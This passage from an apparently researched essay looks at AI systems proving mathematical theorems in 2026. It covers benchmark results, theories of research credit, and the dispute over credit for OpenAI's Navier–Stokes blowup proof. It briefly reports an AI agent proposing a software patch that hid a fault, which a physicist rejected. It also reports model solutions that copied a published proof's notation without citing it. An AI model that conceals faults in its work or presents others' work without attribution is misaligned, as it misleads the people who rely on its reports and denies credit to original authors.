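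For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that passed. The referees' reports show that the solutions varied in how new their ideas were. Problem 2, about Möbius bands, was analogous to one for which its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published a proof. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of them copied his labels and notation without citing the paper, and one followed parts of it line by line. The organisers wrote that they would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism. But the second half of the same solution contained an apparently new construction from six triangles, which surprised the referees.

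In the best solution to Problem 3, about probability, the model proved a family of cases that the referees considered novel. But it failed to retrieve a published theorem covering many more cases, which it would have found by linking its main tool to a well-known conjecture. On Problem 5, about equations with random terms, one system impressed the referees with a correct proof that took a different approach from the human one.

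Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, thinks the problems that no system solved may have been further from published work in their subject and methods, rather than harder. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, also quotes Johannes Schmitt, whose team built the most successful system. Schmitt said that on some unsolved problems the models never found one ingenious idea that the human proof relied on. Both remarks fit Kambhampati's account, in which competence spreads outwards from familiar material.

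The systems did better in October. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, the system built by Schmitt's team, solved nine of ten new problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. Three other systems solved four, three and none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The problems could have human proofs of up to 12 pages, and wrong answers could now lose marks. Because the problems and the scoring changed, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling results from the two rounds. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

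A model can still borrow from related papers when the answer to a problem is unpublished. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), three of the five systems tested in October, including the two best, could search the web. The tests also provide little evidence about whether models can develop new concepts, because each problem requires a proof that answers a given question. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether a model can produce useful definitions or interesting conjectures.

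Open problems also rule out copying a known solution, and they have no upper limit on difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the most interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026 and asked five models to prove or disprove them in Lean, with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. Some of the gap between these results and those on First Proof comes from the extra work of writing proofs in Lean, but First Proof's problems are also guaranteed to have short proofs, unlike the Erdős problems.

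### Repeating the disproof without the internet

In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) at Google tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could find OpenAI's unit distance argument with internet access disabled. Their software ran many copies of the model in parallel, had some criticize the others' proposals, and carried partial results and failed attempts forward between rounds. After 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft. Lin and colleagues say the system independently found the central structure of OpenAI's solution, with towers of number fields and an explicit exponent.

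Lin and colleagues ran the experiment after the disproof was public, so disabling the internet would not have kept the proof from Gemini if it was already in the training data. They don't say when that data ends. The organisers of First Proof used Gemini 3.1 Pro between 23 and 30 April 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's announcement. If Lin and colleagues used the same version, it cannot have learned the disproof in training. This is strong evidence but not conclusive, because a company can update a model without changing its name.

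A model without internet access can still get an answer from people. By then, everyone working on the problem knew that the conjecture was false. If the prompt asked for a counterexample, or if someone chose this run because it was going in the right direction, the model received some of the hints that Gowers listed. Lin and colleagues also report no outside check of the draft and describe it as "pursuing" the new bound.

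Even a perfect version of this experiment would rule out only that the model retrieved the finished disproof. The earlier papers on towers and ideal classes were old enough for both companies' models to have learned from them. If the draft is correct and the model had no hints, two different models combined the same ideas in much the same way. That would make luck a less likely explanation for OpenAI's result. It would also support Wood's view that the counterexample could be found with existing number theory, once somebody spent enough time looking.

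## What research credit requires, and whether it depends on reasoning

Even if researchers established exactly how OpenAI's model found its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, people would still disagree about who deserves credit for it. When Universiteit Leiden announced a statement by mathematicians about AI in *Leiden Declaration* (2026), it raised the question of who gets credit for correct results alongside the question of how to tell a new proof from a reworking of old ones. Knowing whether a proof is new doesn't settle who gets credit, because people use the word "credit" for at least four different things.

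### Four things people call credit

Sometimes credit is a record of what caused a result, so it can include a telescope or a computer program as easily as a person. Credit can also mean recognition for an achievement, which requires competence. Someone who picks the winning lottery numbers causes the win, but it isn't an achievement because it took no skill. Credit can also be a reward that someone deserves, such as a prize or a promotion. A reward is supposed to benefit its recipient, so the recipient needs interests of its own. Finally, taking credit for a result usually means accepting accountability for it, which requires the ability to answer for errors.

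Even people can reason well without earning research credit. A student who proves the triangle lemma without knowing that it is a century old has shown real competence and deserves her teacher's admiration. But journals have no obligation to publish her proof, and a history of the lemma would not mention her.

Researchers have rarely needed to separate the four, because a name on a paper serves all four functions at once. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that scientists have claimed credit and priority mainly through journal publication since the mid-nineteenth century, and that they need credit to get jobs, promotions and funding. A language model doesn't fit this arrangement. It clearly plays a causal role and arguably has competence, but it has no known interests and only a limited ability to answer for its errors.

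### The priority rule

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists fight over priority because they give their discoveries away. Once a result is public, anyone can use it, and the discoverer keeps only "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing it. Under a convention called the priority rule, most of that recognition goes to whoever was first.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) defends the rule as a way to distribute researchers among different approaches to a problem, though it looks unfair to a team that finishes a week late. Suppose two researchers must each choose between method A, which has a 60% chance of working, and method B, which has an independent 50% chance. If everyone who solves the problem gets a full reward, both researchers choose A, and the chance of a solution is 60%.

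Now suppose only the first researcher to solve the problem gets a reward. If both work on A and are equally fast, each has a 30% chance of the reward. A researcher who switches to B has a 35% chance: 20% from cases where B works and A fails, plus 15% from winning half the cases where both work. So one of them switches, and the chance of a solution rises to 80%. Strevens thinks the priority rule suits science because a second success usually adds little to the first.

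*Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) questions that premise. Many published findings may not hold up, so a second success can be very valuable, but the priority rule discourages people from attempting one. Lean removes most of this worry for mathematics, because a proof it has checked doesn't need repeating to confirm that it is correct. A second proof can still be valuable if nobody can understand the first.

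The rule is also less absolute in practice than in theory. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races in structural biology between 1999 and 2017, in which separate teams had worked out the structure of the same molecule before either knew of the other's result. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations. If a winning paper gets 100 citations, the loser gets about 79, or 44% of their combined total. Scientists expected a penalty of 59%. Most of the citation gap came from journal placement, because editors and reviewers at leading journals prefer new results. Hill and Stein suggest that losers might do worse in pure mathematics, where repeating a result has less value than in an experimental field.

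Reputation mattered as well as order. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Citations are a rough measure of recognition, but these figures suggest that recognition depends on more than the quality of the work and the date of publication.

Credit works as an incentive only if someone changes their behaviour in response to it, whether or not the winner reasoned. A model does not normally choose a problem to become famous, though the company running it may. OpenAI can assign its thousands of agents to different methods, so it doesn't need a priority rule to spread them out. The rule still affects companies and human researchers, and a researcher who expects a company to finish first has less reason to start.

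### Credit for being right and credit for achieving something

Philosophers of knowledge have a theory of credit that depends on competence. John Greco argued in 2003 that knowing something means deserving credit for believing the truth, in the sense that one's own abilities are an important part of why the belief is true, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. The archer deserves credit only if the shot hits the target because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the archer doesn't deserve credit for the hit, because it was due to luck.

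Sosa's distinction is useful for proofs. A program that printed random text until Lean accepted a proof would eventually produce a correct one, but only because of Lean's competence as a checker, so the text generator would deserve no recognition. A model that chooses steps because they fit the problem is more like the skilled archer. Most research systems probably fall between these cases, so the recognition would belong partly to the model and partly to the software around it.

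In 2007 Jennifer Lackey raised a problem for theories like Greco's. A visitor to Chicago gets correct directions to the Sears Tower from a passer-by. The visitor knows where the tower is, but the credit for being right belongs mostly to the passer-by. If we loosen the standard so that the visitor deserves credit just for asking someone sensible, people who are right partly by luck may meet it too. A mathematician who asks a model for a proof and checks it in Lean is in much the same position as the visitor. She knows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't follow that she deserves credit for finding out.

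Achievement may require more than competence. Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement consists of a difficult process and an outcome that the process competently brings about. She explains difficulty in terms of effort. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt each, and typing a prompt takes hardly any effort. Although the people who built the model worked hard, they knew how to build a system that proves theorems, but not how to prove these theorems themselves. It is unclear whether the model itself made an effort. Its heavy use of computation doesn't show that it did, since weather forecasting also uses a great deal of computation.

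So a theorem could be proved without the proof being anyone's achievement. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this kind of loss an achievement gap, by analogy with the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person is clearly to blame. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) cites two philosophers who reach a similar conclusion about authorship, describing the output of generative AI as "authorless works". It also cites others who prefer to treat the user and the system as co-authors.

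The mathematician Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, isn't troubled by such a gap. In one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific problem with a large prize, and that people with no expertise can now do it with a satellite receiver. If a famous problem turns out to need only enough computing power, he thinks that is itself a discovery. He may be right about mathematics as a body of truths, but Danaher and Nyholm are more concerned with the people who lose work in which they could achieve something, and his example doesn't address that loss.

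### Four answers to who deserves the credit

*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that only people can receive credit, because an author must be able to answer for the work, which can include revising or withdrawing it. The paper draws on a 2023 argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who publish work made with AI take full responsibility for its faults but find it hard to claim full credit for its merits, because others attribute some of those merits to the system. Blame and credit differ in this way because carelessness is enough to make someone blameworthy, while praise usually requires skill or effort. A person who publishes a machine's proof without reading it can therefore deserve blame if it is wrong but little praise if it is right.

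*What Makes Creation Human?* treats the asymmetry between risk and recognition as an unfair burden on users and as a reason to reserve authorship for people. The asymmetry is unfair to someone who guided the model skilfully and gets no recognition, but it is accurate for someone who typed one prompt. Giving that person full recognition to compensate for the risk would misdescribe what happened. The argument establishes that somebody must answer for a result, but not that the same person discovered it.

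*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) reserves authorship for people on different grounds. In the project it describes, an AI agent did most of the work on a piece of scientific software, while a physicist made three decisive interventions, including redesigning the program and rejecting a patch that hid a fault. The paper argues that credit should depend on how hard a contribution would be to replace rather than on its volume. It adds that the agent lacked "explanatory agency", the capacity to question on its own whether its approach was right and then defend its answer. This claim is about one agent, and the paper accepts that later agents might develop the capacity, so it is not an argument for excluding machines permanently.

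*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an AI system can be a discoverer, and that it deserves substantial credit if there is evidence that it produced the essential new hypothesis, the decisive proof or experiment, and the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. The argument for this view is that mathematicians already credit people this way, without asking how their brains work. By these standards, OpenAI's model has a good claim to the unit distance disproof, because it produced the proof and, as Melanie Matchett Wood said, experts had no particular reason to look for a counterexample without it.

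But both papers rely on whether something else could have done the same work, which is an unreliable guide to who deserves recognition. If Google's Gemini could have found the unit distance argument by itself, neither company's model was irreplaceable. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, so either could have replaced the other, but people still credit both. Asking what would have happened without a contributor is a better way to work out what they added to the world than to judge how well they did the work.

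A third group of claimants is the people whose work the model used. Citations are the main reward scientists get for making their ideas public. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* argues that generative AI weakens this link between publication and reward, because people can't claim credit for uses of their work that no one can observe. Mossel's charge of automated plagiarism adds a moral objection to this practical one. The case for credit is strong when a proof depends on an identifiable idea, as the non-sofic group result did on the papers by Kun and Thom, but weaker for everyone whose writing was in the training data. Mathematicians also learn from thousands of texts they never cite, and dividing credit for one theorem among millions of authors would give each a negligible share.

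This claim holds even if the model reasoned. A human mathematician who builds brilliantly on someone's lemma still has to cite the lemma.

The remaining answer is to record every contribution without assigning praise. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes extending the lists that journals use to describe each contributor's role, and having software trace contributions automatically. *AICID* (2026) proposes a unique identifier for each AI author, linked to the person who operates it, because databases cannot currently distinguish human authors from AI ones. This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide whether models reason before recording what they did. The record will still be useful if opinion on that question changes.

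*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that records are enough. Universities use credit to decide whom to hire and promote, so they will need a substitute if credit disappears. Records also depend on researchers' honesty. A watermark can identify text written by a machine, but it can't show that a machine found a theorem, because the theorem can be reworded. The paper also cites thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. As long as disclosure lowers trust, researchers will have a reason not to disclose, especially those who used AI most.

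### Three verdicts and four kinds of credit

Suppose a person asks a model to complete a long proof, the model supplies a missing lemma, and the person publishes the result. The table shows who would have a claim to credit for the lemma if researchers found out how the model produced it.

| Kind of credit | The model retrieved the lemma | The model recombined two papers | The model reasoned its way to a new idea |
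|---|---|---|---|
| Record of causes | The source, the model and the person | Both sources, the model and the person | The model, the person and any sources it built on |
| Recognition | The source's author, and whoever saw that the lemma would help | The authors for the two pieces, and the model or person that fitted them together | The model, if competence is enough; perhaps nobody, if achievement needs effort |
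| Reward | The source's author, and perhaps the person | Both authors, and perhaps the person | People who built or guided the model, and the model only if it has interests |
| Accountability | The person who published the proof | The person who published the proof | The person who published the proof |

Accountability stays the same in every column. Someone who publishes a false lemma has to correct it, whether it came from an old paper or a new idea. The entries in the record of causes change, but the model appears in all three columns because it supplied the lemma for the proof. The verdict can move a reward between people, for instance from the person who wrote the prompt to the author of a forgotten paper. It can't make the model a suitable recipient, because reasoning well doesn't imply having interests.

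Recognition depends more than other parts of research credit on whether a model reasons or recombines human work, but even here the distinction matters less than it seems to. If Poincaré was right that invention consists in choosing useful combinations, a model that chose two papers out of millions and identified why they fit together has shown the kind of competence that people admire in mathematicians. It might also have reasoned in doing so. A model that only found the lemma deserves recognition for a good search, which is a different achievement.

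Using the table also requires knowing which column applies. Outsiders usually don't know, so a journal that based credit on the column would often be unable to apply its rule.

### Lucky discoverers and uncredited helpers

Human cases cast doubt on the common arguments that a model deserves credit because it reasoned, or deserves none because it did not.

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, found a faint noise in their antenna that remained after they checked the equipment and cleared out pigeon droppings. A Princeton group that had been preparing to search for radiation left over from the early universe explained that the noise was this radiation. Penzias and Wilson shared the 1978 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery, but the Princeton group did not.

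Penzias and Wilson received great credit for a discovery without inferring that the noise they had detected came from the early universe. But they reasoned carefully about what else could cause the noise, which a less careful team would probably have ignored. The competence that earns credit can therefore lie in noticing something and ruling out other explanations, while someone else supplies the idea. A model that tries thousands of constructions and recognises the one that works could have a similar claim to credit.

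The Princeton group's case counts against the opposite inference, that good reasoning earns credit. Its members reasoned well, and their explanation gave the discovery its importance, but they did not get the prize. Losing teams in Hill and Stein's races also reasoned about as well as the winners and received less recognition. A referee who finds a gap in someone's proof and explains how to repair it stays anonymous, and most mathematicians don't consider this unjust, because she agreed to the role.

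Research credit is sometimes assigned unjustly. Merton became famous for describing the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than obscure ones for similar work. His paper on the effect relied heavily on interviews by Harriet Zuckerman, but he published it under his name alone. In 1973 he wrote that the paper should clearly have had joint authorship. He later added that writing a paper is "not necessarily sufficient grounds for designating oneself as its sole author", and the same applies to a person who writes up a model's proof.

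Merton thought Zuckerman deserved credit because he had used her material so extensively, and he didn't need to establish what had gone on in her mind. She could also claim more than a mention, because she had a career that joint authorship would have helped. Showing that a model reasoned isn't enough to show that it deserves credit. Its reasoning must also have contributed to the result, and a model must be able to hold the kind of credit in question. Most of the disagreement is about what kinds of credit a model can hold, which experiments on reasoning can't resolve.

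### Consciousness and moral status

A record of causes doesn't require consciousness. Recognition probably doesn't either, at least if it means a judgement that something performed well. Chess players admire a computer's move without supposing that the computer enjoyed playing it. Someone who thinks admiration must also honour its object will say that the players really admire the move or the programmers rather than the computer.

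If a model has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it, a reward such as a prize can't benefit it. An organisation has no experiences of its own either, but a prize can benefit its members. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, the people on the panel had reason to be pleased. A prize awarded to a model would in practice benefit the company that owns the model.

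Moral status, which means that one's interests matter for their own sake, is not enough to earn research credit. Most people think a dog has moral status, but they don't list a dog as an author for finding a fossil. If a model turned out to be conscious, people might owe it decent treatment even if all its proofs were copied. They might also owe it a reward for good work, though a citation might not benefit it. A model's moral status and its research credit therefore need separate arguments.

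Accountability requires being able to explain and correct the work, and facing consequences if it is wrong. Models are closer to managing the first. A model can answer questions about a proof and often repair a gap, although its explanation may not describe how it found the proof. It can't lose its reputation or its job if the proof is wrong. Companies can bear consequences without being conscious, because they have money and employees and courts can make them pay. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* treats scientific credit as distinct from legal responsibility. If that is right, a system could receive recognition while a person or company answered for its mistakes.

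### Results or understanding

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, argued that mathematicians produce human understanding of mathematics and that theorems are only part of that work. His argument questions the assumption, made so far in this section, that proving a theorem is what deserves credit. He thought mathematicians' emphasis on "theorem-credits" slowed progress. In a soccer match, one or two players score the goals, but the rest of the team's effort isn't wasted. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a theorem depends on ideas that a whole group has developed, and the theorem is useful only if others learn it.

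Thurston's evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", although he thought many interesting questions remained. He blamed this on the style of his papers, which were hard to learn from, and on his own mistaken belief that people mainly wanted answers. They wanted to understand the subject themselves, and they also needed credit for theorems of their own.

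*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often quote Thurston's essay out of context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematicians who announced results without complete proofs and had used Thurston's work as an example, so he was partly defending himself. They replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that he was "a mathematician of extraordinary power" and should be careful about generalising from his own experience. They accepted that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but thought much of his analysis applied better to other sciences, which have less effective ways of establishing reliability. Lean has since made reliability easier to establish, which strengthens Thurston's side of the argument because mathematicians who can check a proof by computer have less need to reward people for getting the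 details right.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives a more recent example of credit going to the wrong work. David Bessis became known for solving an old conjecture in geometry. He thinks the real innovation was a pair of definitions in his earlier preprint, which he never submitted to a journal, and he calls the person who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the person who wrote the definitions. He also announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote down the proof. He hoped somebody else would, but nobody did, and he concluded that claiming the result had removed the incentive to write it up.

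The same problem became urgent in September 2026. Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote in about a week. The declaration came a week after AI solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. By 16 September, the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures.

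The declaration argues that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now treat these problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work properly. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that this can happen even when one person produces the answers.

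The declaration drew several criticisms. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) observes that mathematicians offered a million dollars for the solution to each prize problem and never excluded computers. He adds that nobody complained when Grigori Perelman, who was hardly part of the community, solved one of the problems in 2002. The first point is fair, but the comparison with Perelman is less convincing because other mathematicians could study his proof and learn from its ideas, which is what the medallists want from a solution.

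M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding is the goal. But he writes that universities have spent decades counting papers, and that it would be strange to "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at producing what universities chose to reward. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to demand changes to the reward system.

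Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, disagrees about the goal. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to mathematicians who are the reverse. He counts himself among the problem-solvers and doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, also thinks it can be enormously valuable to know that a statement is true, even if the proof isn't illuminating. But he regards the work as unfinished until he sees why the statement is true, and he says that the people who finish it need time and recognition.

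Strevens's defence of the priority rule works where a second success adds little. But if the first proof of a theorem is 17 million lines that nobody has read, a short, readable second proof may add more than the first. A rule that rewards only the first would then direct effort away from the more valuable work, as Bessis's slide did on a small scale. Mathematicians could instead recognise both whoever settled the question and, separately, whoever made the answer understandable.

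In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026), Andrew Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn and not the well-known AI researcher, proposes changing both the definition of a mathematician and the way mathematicians earn credit along Thurston's lines. He also opposes the use of these models on other grounds. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests more specifically that universities give credit for "motivated explanations", which explain how someone could have thought of an idea. Unlike a proof, which can begin with a definition, a motivated explanation may introduce a definition only after showing what problem it solves. It may also start with a wrong idea and correct it. For the triangle lemma, it would have to explain why anyone would think of adding up the links of two linked points.

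Sanderson admits that no equivalent of Lean could check such explanations, but readers can ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from. He also notes that Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing a large collection of explanations by experts, a job Gowers said he probably wouldn't have been offered without a Fields Medal. Under the current system, people seem to need theorem-credits before they can spend time explaining things.

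If models learned to explain well, rewarding explanation would not keep them out of the competition for long. Idrissi finds their exposition poor because they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the main point in a passing phrase. Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but stay weak at everything else. If a model wrote the explanation that finally made the Riemann proof clear to people, it would have done what Thurston thought mathematicians were for, and mathematicians would again have to decide whether to credit the model, its makers or the authors it learned from.

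## Who was credited for recent discoveries made with AI

In September 2026, mathematicians had to decide whom to credit for results about the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September, about 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced related results, which they had obtained partly with OpenAI's software. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

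### Why the outside force matters

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the density is constant, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Without viscosity, these become the Euler equations.

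The Millennium Prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem statement, which allows four answers, labeled A to D. Under A and B the motion always stays smooth, and under C and D it can break down. C and D allow an outside force if it is smooth, meaning that neither the force nor any of its rates of change has jumps or kinks.

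Allowing a force *f* makes it easy to write down a flow that blows up. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* points out that any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if *f* is defined as what remains after the other terms. But when the speed becomes infinite, this force usually does too, so the breakdown comes from the force instead of the fluid. The hard part is finding a flow whose enormous terms cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

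OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin column. If *τ* is the time left before blowup, the column's radius shrinks like *τ*^(1/2), its length shrinks like *τ*^(1/2 − *h*), and its speed grows like *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a positive number below 1/100. The column's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, so the energy shrinks like *τ*^(1/2 − 3*h*). If *h* is 0.005, then when *τ* falls 10,000-fold, the speed rises about 105-fold and the column's energy falls about 87-fold.

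The column joins a calmer outer flow in a ring-shaped region around it. Momentum doesn't balance there, and correcting the imbalance with an outside force would take an infinite force. The proof instead adds small oscillating pulses. Fluid moving outwards in a pulse carries slightly more spin than average, and fluid moving inwards carries slightly less, so both movements transfer spin outwards even though the oscillations average to zero. These transfers cancel the infinite part of the imbalance, and after further corrections the remaining force is smooth.

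### The work that came before

Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blowup of the Euler equations in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Their fluid could interact with a wall, but the prize problem has no wall. Fefferman explained that "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff."

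Most researchers then followed Hou and Luo in using computers to simulate a blowup and bound the errors. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't use computers in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised. By 2023 the two had proved that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force. Their proof combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, but the combined force need not be smooth. In a simpler sum, the waves sin *x*, ½ sin 4*x*, ¼ sin 16*x* and so on are all smooth, but their steepest slopes are 1, 2, 4 and so on, and their sum has no well-defined slope anywhere.

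Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster said progress was slow for most of a year. On 15 August they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids driven by buoyancy. A week later they had checked the proof in Lean. They also believed they had a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but had not verified it. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but he released them early after hearing that news of the work had reached OpenAI. He apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop."

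Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made the approach possible, and said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Terence Tao's post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* also describes the new results as building on their work. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

The paper OpenAI released on 8 September cited 16 works, none by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. It did cite Buckmaster, for a 2019 paper on a different question about the equations. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said that OpenAI's solution "does not come out of a vacuum" and follows a closely related strategy by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The society listed their work as references 6 to 8 in OpenAI's paper, so OpenAI must have added the citations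 after the release. The August results had led to a similar complaint about missing sources. The added citations improve the attribution, but they don't show whether the model used those papers.

### What people at OpenAI decided

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Over the next few days, people at the company made a series of decisions:

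- They acted on the rumour, and set the model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others.
- They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others.
- They added easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours.
- They concluded from this success that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
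- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.
- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received results from the other groups. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. The agents finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version of the proof.

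Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge that the model had worked "with very little human input." Buckmaster says this turned out to be false. The two may mean different kinds of input. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck said nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the team could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. In its account of the run, OpenAI mentions no mathematical idea from a person. But people decided where the effort should go, which is the part of invention that Poincaré valued most.

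Some of these decisions helped the agents more than others. Assigning all four statements to different groups gave no clue about which were true. However, the agents working on C and D were told to look for a blowup, which is much like the first hint Timothy Gowers listed for the unit distance problem. Moving agents to Navier–Stokes relied on a judgement about what the Euler result meant. The rumour also helped because, although it was wrong about what Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved, it suggested that a model could now solve problems this difficult. The software developer Simon Willison compares this on his blog to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw may be enough for someone with AI agents to find it.

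### Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's

Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain that the rumour was probably about him. He did not name the problem or the method in his email. The mathematician replied the same day, offering computing power and asking for details so that they could avoid competing. Bubeck says Alpöge had also contacted an OpenAI employee that week. In its published account, OpenAI mentions neither contact and says it approached the two mathematicians after it finished checking its proof on 6 September.

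Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took up the pair's method. He based it on the smooth force in OpenAI's proof. Almost nobody else he knew was taking that route, and he thought a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to choose it within days. OpenAI's explanation is that it tried all four statements in the official problem, including C and D, which allow a force. That explains why some agents considered a force, but not when or why the main effort went there, which only the agents' logs could show.

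OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* is evidence that the company's model could make progress independently. It proves a blowup without any outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done, so the model cannot have copied that result from them. It is less clear how independent the Navier–Stokes proof was. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, based partly on a press briefing by Bubeck, says that the proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI's written account says that the proofs "differ significantly." Both could be right if the proofs share a general strategy but differ in their construction.

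OpenAI first said that nobody had accessed the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company told The New York Times the next day that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier part of the project, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts.

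The data rules don't settle the question either. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. TNW could not say which kind of account the mathematicians had used. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. That copy could not have included the pair's announcement, which came two days after the agents finished, but it could have included the published papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

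The accounts differ most over authorship. Bubeck first messaged Alpöge when he thought the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and he promised them "all the academic accolades." When he learned they had solved the forced Euler problem instead, the two sides discussed other arrangements. In one, the pair would publish their Euler result first and OpenAI would publish the next day. In another, Buckmaster would write a new paper presenting OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster declined both.

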